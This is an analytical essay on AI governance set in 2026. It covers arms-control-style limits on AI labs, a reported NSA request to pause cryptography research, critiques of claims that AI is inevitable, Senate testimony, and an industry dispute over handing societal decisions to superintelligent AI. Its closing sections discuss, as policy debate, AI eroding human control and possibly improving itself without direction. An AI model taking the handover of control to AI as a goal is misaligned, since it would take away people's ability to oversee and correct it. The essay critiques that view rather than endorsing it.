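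Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the scores aren't comparable. His more fundamental objection is that perplexity measures a model before its later training by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own index of abilities. A limit on perplexity alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. When diplomats limited the number of missiles in the 1970s, both superpowers similarly responded by putting more warheads on each one.

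Even a well-designed agreement would have critics. Allyn's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports the objection that a slowdown among the leading companies could entrench their power just as others are trying to catch up. If those others don't join, they may overtake the companies that stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. So far they have made proposals and paused separately, without an agreement that binds them all.

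### A request to stop breaking codes

Code-breaking offers as clear a military advantage as any use of AI. On December 3, *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed the request.

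The companies answered on December 5 without mentioning a pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards, and both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years early. They also endorsed cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

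Accounts differ on what the government asked for. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether every company had complied. Two days later the NSA pushed back on such reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It is therefore too early to count the episode as restraint or refusal.

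If the request was real, it would be an unusually good test of Barnett and colleagues' rule, because the advantage is obvious beforehand. Goldwasser's argument favours their side, and the two companies' separate discoveries support it, since a third group could probably make the same discoveries. But a temporary pause could still be useful. Banks and hospitals need time to replace their codes, and if secrecy delays an attacker by two years, many of them may have finished by then. The companies already rely on this kind of delay by keeping their methods secret.

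VandeHei also reports that the administration has secretly rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models. If so, public records understate how often governments have restrained AI developers, and outsiders cannot judge how well those restraints worked.

### Two convenient lists

The lists of examples in this debate come from people looking for particular answers. Barnett and colleagues found three failures and explained away two exceptions. Thierry lists about a dozen successes and none of those failures. AI Impacts openly searched for cases of restraint, partly by brainstorming and asking around. That is a reasonable way to learn how restraint works, but not how often it works. If people had tried to limit a hundred technologies, each side could find ten good examples whether the limits had worked 10% of the time or 90%.

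Thierry counts nuclear weapons as a success of restraint, while Barnett and colleagues count them as a failure. Successful restraint is also easier to overlook, because a project that a committee turned down leaves only a few pages in an archive, while a smuggled machine may start an industry.

A fairer sample would come from a record made before the outcomes were known. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates adopted declarations against dropping explosives from balloons or similar craft, firing shells filled with poison gas, and using bullets that expand inside the body. Within 20 years armies had bombed cities from the air and used gas on a huge scale, but they mostly kept to the ban on expanding bullets, the weapon that offered the smallest advantage. This fits Barnett and colleagues' rule. Yet in the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large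 stocks of gas and did not use it in battle, partly because they feared retaliation, so the limit on gas, which had clearly failed by 1918, looked much stronger in 1945.

Three weapons are too few to estimate a success rate. The sample is also biased because it leaves out submarines, which the delegates discussed banning but too many governments wanted to keep.

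## Studies of the language of inevitability

People are less likely to try to limit a technology if they think limits always fail. Some critics therefore study the effects of the inevitability claim as well as whether it is true. Langdon Winner's *Prophets of Inevitability* (MIT Technology Review, 1998) makes the main charge, that technological trends will probably become inescapable if everyone thinks they are.

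One of Winner's examples was a magazine article about electronic tracking. Its author feared that the systems would make everyone "slaves of the state" but asked for no new law and concluded, "Let the chips fall where they may." If talk of inevitability discouraged legislators, it did not do so everywhere. Twenty years later, a European Union law gave Europeans extensive rights over their personal data, while the US Congress had passed nothing comparable.

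### From belief to faster development

Critics argue that people who believe advanced AI is coming invest in it and go to work on it, which makes their rivals afraid of losing. In this account, governments share the fear and regulate less, so development speeds up, which seems to confirm the original belief.

The step from belief to investment has the best support. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) draws on research by Mads Borup, Harro van Lente and others into how promises about a technology attract money, skilled staff and legitimacy, which make the promises more likely to come true. But investors need only think that a technology might be profitable. Someone who gives a company a one in ten chance of success will still invest if success would return 30 times the money. This research is evidence about optimism in general, and only indirectly about inevitability.

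Fisher and Severini argue that belief in AGI could start the race that produces it, and they focus on fear among rivals. They want the standard case for a coming singularity to include a "competition explosion" as well as an intelligence explosion. In their view, doubt gives governments and companies room to decide for themselves.

Their argument also needs competitors to believe that the winner gains a large advantage. A company that expected AGI to be easy to copy would do better to wait and copy it, even if it thought AGI was inevitable. A government might still race to build AGI that it thought was preventable, if it expected AGI to be decisive in war. The expected advantage therefore probably matters more than the belief in inevitability. That belief does add pessimism about agreements, since nobody holds back when their rivals seem certain to go ahead.

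In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. The next year the United States and Britain, worried about falling behind, started large programmes of their own, so Japan's confidence in AI had evidently led others to invest. But the methods were inadequate, and belief alone could not produce thinking machines in the way that fear alone can bring down a bank. The programmes did not achieve what enthusiasts expected, and funding for AI shrank.

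Belief can also speed up a technology without being the main reason it develops. Suppose $1 billion of investment in AI creates enough excitement to attract another $500 million, which attracts $250 million, and so on. The total approaches $2 billion, so excitement has doubled the investment. If each round attracted 90% as much as the one before, the total would approach $10 billion. The process could continue indefinitely on excitement alone only if each round attracted at least as much as the one before. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI.

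| Step | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Belief brings investment and staff | Research on promises about earlier technologies | A way to separate inevitability from expected profit |
| Investment makes rivals afraid | The government programmes of the 1980s | An estimate of how much the fear adds |
| Fear weakens regulation | Politicians and executives use the argument | Proof that it changed a law |
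| Weaker regulation speeds development | Strict rules slowed other technologies, such as nuclear power | A comparison for AI |

Investment can speed up development directly, so the belief could partly fulfil itself even if it had no effect on regulation.

### What senators said

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines the language of senators and witnesses in six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Industry witnesses and senators often agreed that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies had to build it to protect American values.

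William Dally, chief scientist at the chip maker Nvidia, told senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", because anyone can copy published algorithms. Senator Cory Booker also said that nobody could put the genie back. Some experts wanted a pause, but Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said "I don't think it's going to happen" and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Sam Altman contrasted giving society time to adjust with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice, because it omits the option of not building the system.

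Leach concludes that the industry's belief affected how senators saw their own job. The testimony shows that the senators shared this belief, but not that they learned it from the witnesses. Booker mentioned the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker could not have taken the metaphor from Dally's testimony.

The witnesses were also more varied than Leach's abstract suggests in saying that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". In Leach's own table, eight of the 21 came purely from technology companies. Another five had past or present ties to the industry, but they included well-known critics of it. Two witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the letter calling for the pause that Blumenthal dismissed. Yet Russell, an academic, valued AGI at $14 quadrillion or more and called this "a huge magnet in the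 future pulling us forward".

Leach argues that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider slowing AI or limiting the power of AI companies. But in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to get a licence from an independent body. The plan did not become law in that Congress, and Leach may be right that resignation kept stronger measures off the agenda. Still, Blumenthal could doubt that a pause would happen without having given up on regulation.

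Leach also finds a contradiction in the industry's testimony, which described AI as both unstoppable and so fragile that heavy regulation could stifle it. The two claims are compatible if AI is unstoppable worldwide and only America's lead is fragile. But the testimony is then an argument against the United States regulating alone, and an international agreement would address that concern.

Executives have since combined talk of inevitability with requests for rules. In April, Axios' *AI backlash grows as industry splits on how to tell its story* (2026) reported that Altman had presented AI as an inevitable force like electricity or the internet. By July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were calling in writing for regulation, and Washington had twice intervened to restrict or delay access to advanced models. These events do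 not fit the charge's assumption of a simple link between talk of inevitability and weak regulation, although companies may prefer rules that suit them.

### Two essays and three manifestos

Barkett compares two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's "The Intelligence Age", which runs to about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about ten times as long. Barkett treats both as attempts to create a "sociotechnical imaginary", a term that the scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim use for a vision of a desirable future that institutions promote and many people come to share. Barkett finds four common techniques:

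- Both writers present themselves as sober and then make sweeping prophecies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
- They present AI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to an "Intelligence Age", with little sign that companies and investors chose the route.
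- They admit that there are risks, but the admission hardly changes the forecast.
- They make their companies seem necessary without discussing profits or competitors, partly by using "we" for both humanity and the company.

Barkett argues that two rivals with such different styles would not write alike unless leading the industry pushed them to. But Amodei and Anthropic's other founders came from OpenAI, so a shared background could also explain the similarity, and two essays are too few to separate the two explanations.

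It is also hard to see what either man could have written to escape the charge, since Barkett counts both modesty and admitting risks as techniques. Barkett does offer a test, which is whether a qualification narrows the claims that follow, and Amodei passes it at least once. He lists things that intelligence cannot hurry, such as slow experiments, and for that reason predicts change over years instead of days. Barkett also takes Altman's phrase "deep learning worked" as a sign that Altman hides the decisions behind AI, but Altman's next sentence mentions that people devoted more and more resources to it.

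Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find determinism among AI's critics as well as its promoters. They analysed one text from each of three camps, looking at the future it describes, the interests it favours, its view of science and how much it leaves to human choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments create an "off switch" for its development. The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology and free markets to bring abundance if governments do not interfere. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does now, expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist.

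Calling all three determinist uses the word too loosely. A doctor who says a patient will die without surgery is recommending a choice, and so is MIRI when it asks for an off switch. DAIR explicitly defends the right to refuse harmful technology, as Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge. Their comparison better supports a different criticism, that each camp presents only two futures, its own remedy or disaster, and leaves out the less dramatic options.

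They also cite a study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable. The two describe a "lock-in", in which a government that has spent money and promised results feels obliged to continue. This is plausible for spending but less so for regulation, because France and Germany described AI in similar terms to the United States and are now subject to the EU's AI Act, which is far more demanding than American federal law.

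### Whether anyone is to blame

The language of inevitability can also excuse the people who use it. If an outcome is fixed, the people who help bring it about make no difference, so they seem blameless. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes a man building AI at a large laboratory who expects it to rule over humanity permanently. He would prefer another outcome but says of superintelligence that "we cannot stop at this point". Teslo thought the man sounded resigned, as if someone else had already settled the question.

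People who hold this view still recruit. Mechanize hires engineers to help automate jobs that its founders say machines will take over anyway. If the engineers made no difference, the company would have no reason to pay them. The founders can reply that engineers affect how soon automation arrives and who profits from it. This reply is consistent with the weak inevitability claim, but it also means the company is partly responsible for the timing.

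Suppose a company's work brings an invention forward from 2036 to 2034. The company is partly responsible for what happens in the two extra years, but not for the invention's existence in 2040. Its responsibility includes any lives the invention saves in those two years and any wages workers lose before they have had time to retrain. If it takes credit for the lives, it cannot disown the lost wages by arguing that both were bound to happen.

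Responsibility may not depend on making a difference. If ten people push a stranger's car off a cliff when nine would have been enough, each can truthfully say that the car would have gone over without them, but few people would excuse all ten for that reason.

People who expect advanced AI can still work to limit its dangers, but critics sometimes go too far and treat any such expectation as surrender. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to create international tools for slowing AI down if it begins to advance beyond human control. Signing made sense only if they thought people could still affect the pace. Amodei, who plans to give outside evaluators employee-level access, similarly assumes that people can make AI safer. Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech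 industry* (2026) reports that OpenAI has promised such access too.

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, Eisikovits (2024) advises readers to notice who is calling AI inevitable, because companies that sell AI profit if customers think they have no alternative. These companies can still be right, so their interest is a reason to check the claim rather than reject it. Eisikovits gives the example of smartphones, which Americans treated as a fact of life until school districts began to ban them. The bans changed where children use phones but didn't make phones disappear, which is consistent with the weak inevitability claim.

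### Who "we" are

Critics of inevitability claims usually answer that people have a choice, but often don't say which people. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) called its 2025 Human Development Report *A Matter of Choice*. United Nations University, commenting on the report, wrote that AI's path depends on "the choices we make about trust, capability and cooperation". UNDP's *Where the AI arc bends* is more specific and mentions institutions, incentives and investment.

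*The UN Says AI Is a Matter of Choice. Whose Choice, Exactly?* (King's Global Affairs, 2026) summarises a critique of the UN report by Juan Grigera, who studies technology and development at King's College London. Grigera welcomes the report's break with determinism but objects to its use of "we", because a worker who loses a job through an algorithm's decision had no part in choosing the algorithm. He also analysed the report's grammar and found that it mentions AI about ten times a page. About twice a page, AI is the subject of the sentence, with verbs such as "surges" or "promises". The report mentions the companies that build AI only in passing.

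The grammar is weak evidence by itself, since people say that electricity transformed factories without supposing that nobody built the power stations. The omission of the companies is a more serious problem, because a government that wants to change AI's direction has to know whose decisions to influence. By the report's own figures, one company makes 92% of the chips used to train AI, and three provide 67% of cloud computing. Grigera adds that fewer than 20 corporations have produced almost every notable model since 2014. With so few companies involved, "we" is misleading, and the real decision-makers are easy to find.

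Even changes that look like help for workers can reduce their choices. The report uses "augmentation" well over a hundred times for AI that assists people instead of replacing them. Grigera gives the example of a council officer who used to write replies to residents and now approves machine-written ones. The employer chose this change, which left the officer with fewer decisions to make. Grigera warns that hopeful talk of choice could lead to public money and development aid going to the companies that narrow everyone else's options.

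*Down with AI doom* (Devlin, 2026) argues that "we", meaning consumers and citizens, have the numbers and the spending power to push back. But in a survey by Devlin's institute, 70% of respondents said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible for them. One respondent pointed out that a person can stop using AI and still be exposed to it. For example, a job applicant cannot refuse an employer's screening software without giving up the chance of a job. Consumer pressure may work when customers can refuse a product, such as a chatbot, but protecting job applicants probably requires a law.

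### The argument over handing decisions to AI

In November, AI leaders argued over whether people will, or should, hand important decisions to machines. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent AI. This forecast and this recommendation need separate evidence. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei said that people would want AI to take over life-or-death decisions. He also said that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decided less well.

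Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's article, which it had published. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

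Amodei's distinction is clear for cars but less so for government offices. Deciding a claim for disability benefit is a task, but if an AI decides every claim, it is in practice setting part of a country's welfare policy. A handover could therefore happen one task at a time without anybody voting for it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science.

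Amodei also accused rivals of using slogans about human control while building much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Williams (2026) responds in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

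Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said in a Harvard lecture in October that people in the industry share this expectation because they think a handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and he urged his audience to reject the consensus. He later published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on OpenAI's website as his own view, not the company's. Nobody knows how widespread the expectation is. Williams cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of people in AI safety support a handover, but supporting it is different from expecting it.

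Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that the only real alternative to handing control to AI is not to build superintelligence, because every other plan he has seen is either at least as bad or too unstable to last. If he is right, executives cannot treat superintelligence as unavoidable and a handover as avoidable. To defend both positions, they would have to describe a lasting arrangement in which people control machines far more capable than themselves. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan.

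On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In a statement from his office, he warned that AI may soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. It is clearer than usual whom Burnham means by "we", since he is asking particular governments to act. But one government cannot promise what its successors will do, so keeping control "always" depends on institutions that can last longer than a prime minister's time in office.

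### What the words cause

Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) urges journalists, academics and policymakers to stop repeating companies' claims that AI is inevitable. This is reasonable advice about any unproven claim, but nobody yet knows how much difference it would make. Barkett acknowledges having no evidence about how readers respond to the two essays. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether determinist ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route.

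Telling people that they cannot stop AI might provoke them. Winner feared that talk of inevitability would make the public passive, but Devlin reports that a feeling of powerlessness is adding to resentment of technology companies, and describes lawsuits, marches against data centres and letters to members of parliament. Castro mentions a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community. Many of them may have been worried about their electricity bills, so the survey is not proof of a backlash against the language of inevitability.

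An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers could give 2,000 people the same article about AI and add one sentence to each copy. A randomly chosen half would read that nobody can stop AI, and the rest that governments will decide how it develops. Researchers would then ask everyone whether they support licensing AI developers. If support differed between the groups by six percentage points or more, the experiment would probably detect it. It would not show how the same sentence affects an investor with a billion dollars to spend or a government that fears its rivals. To study that, researchers would need minutes of the meetings where these people made their decisions, which companies and governments rarely publish.
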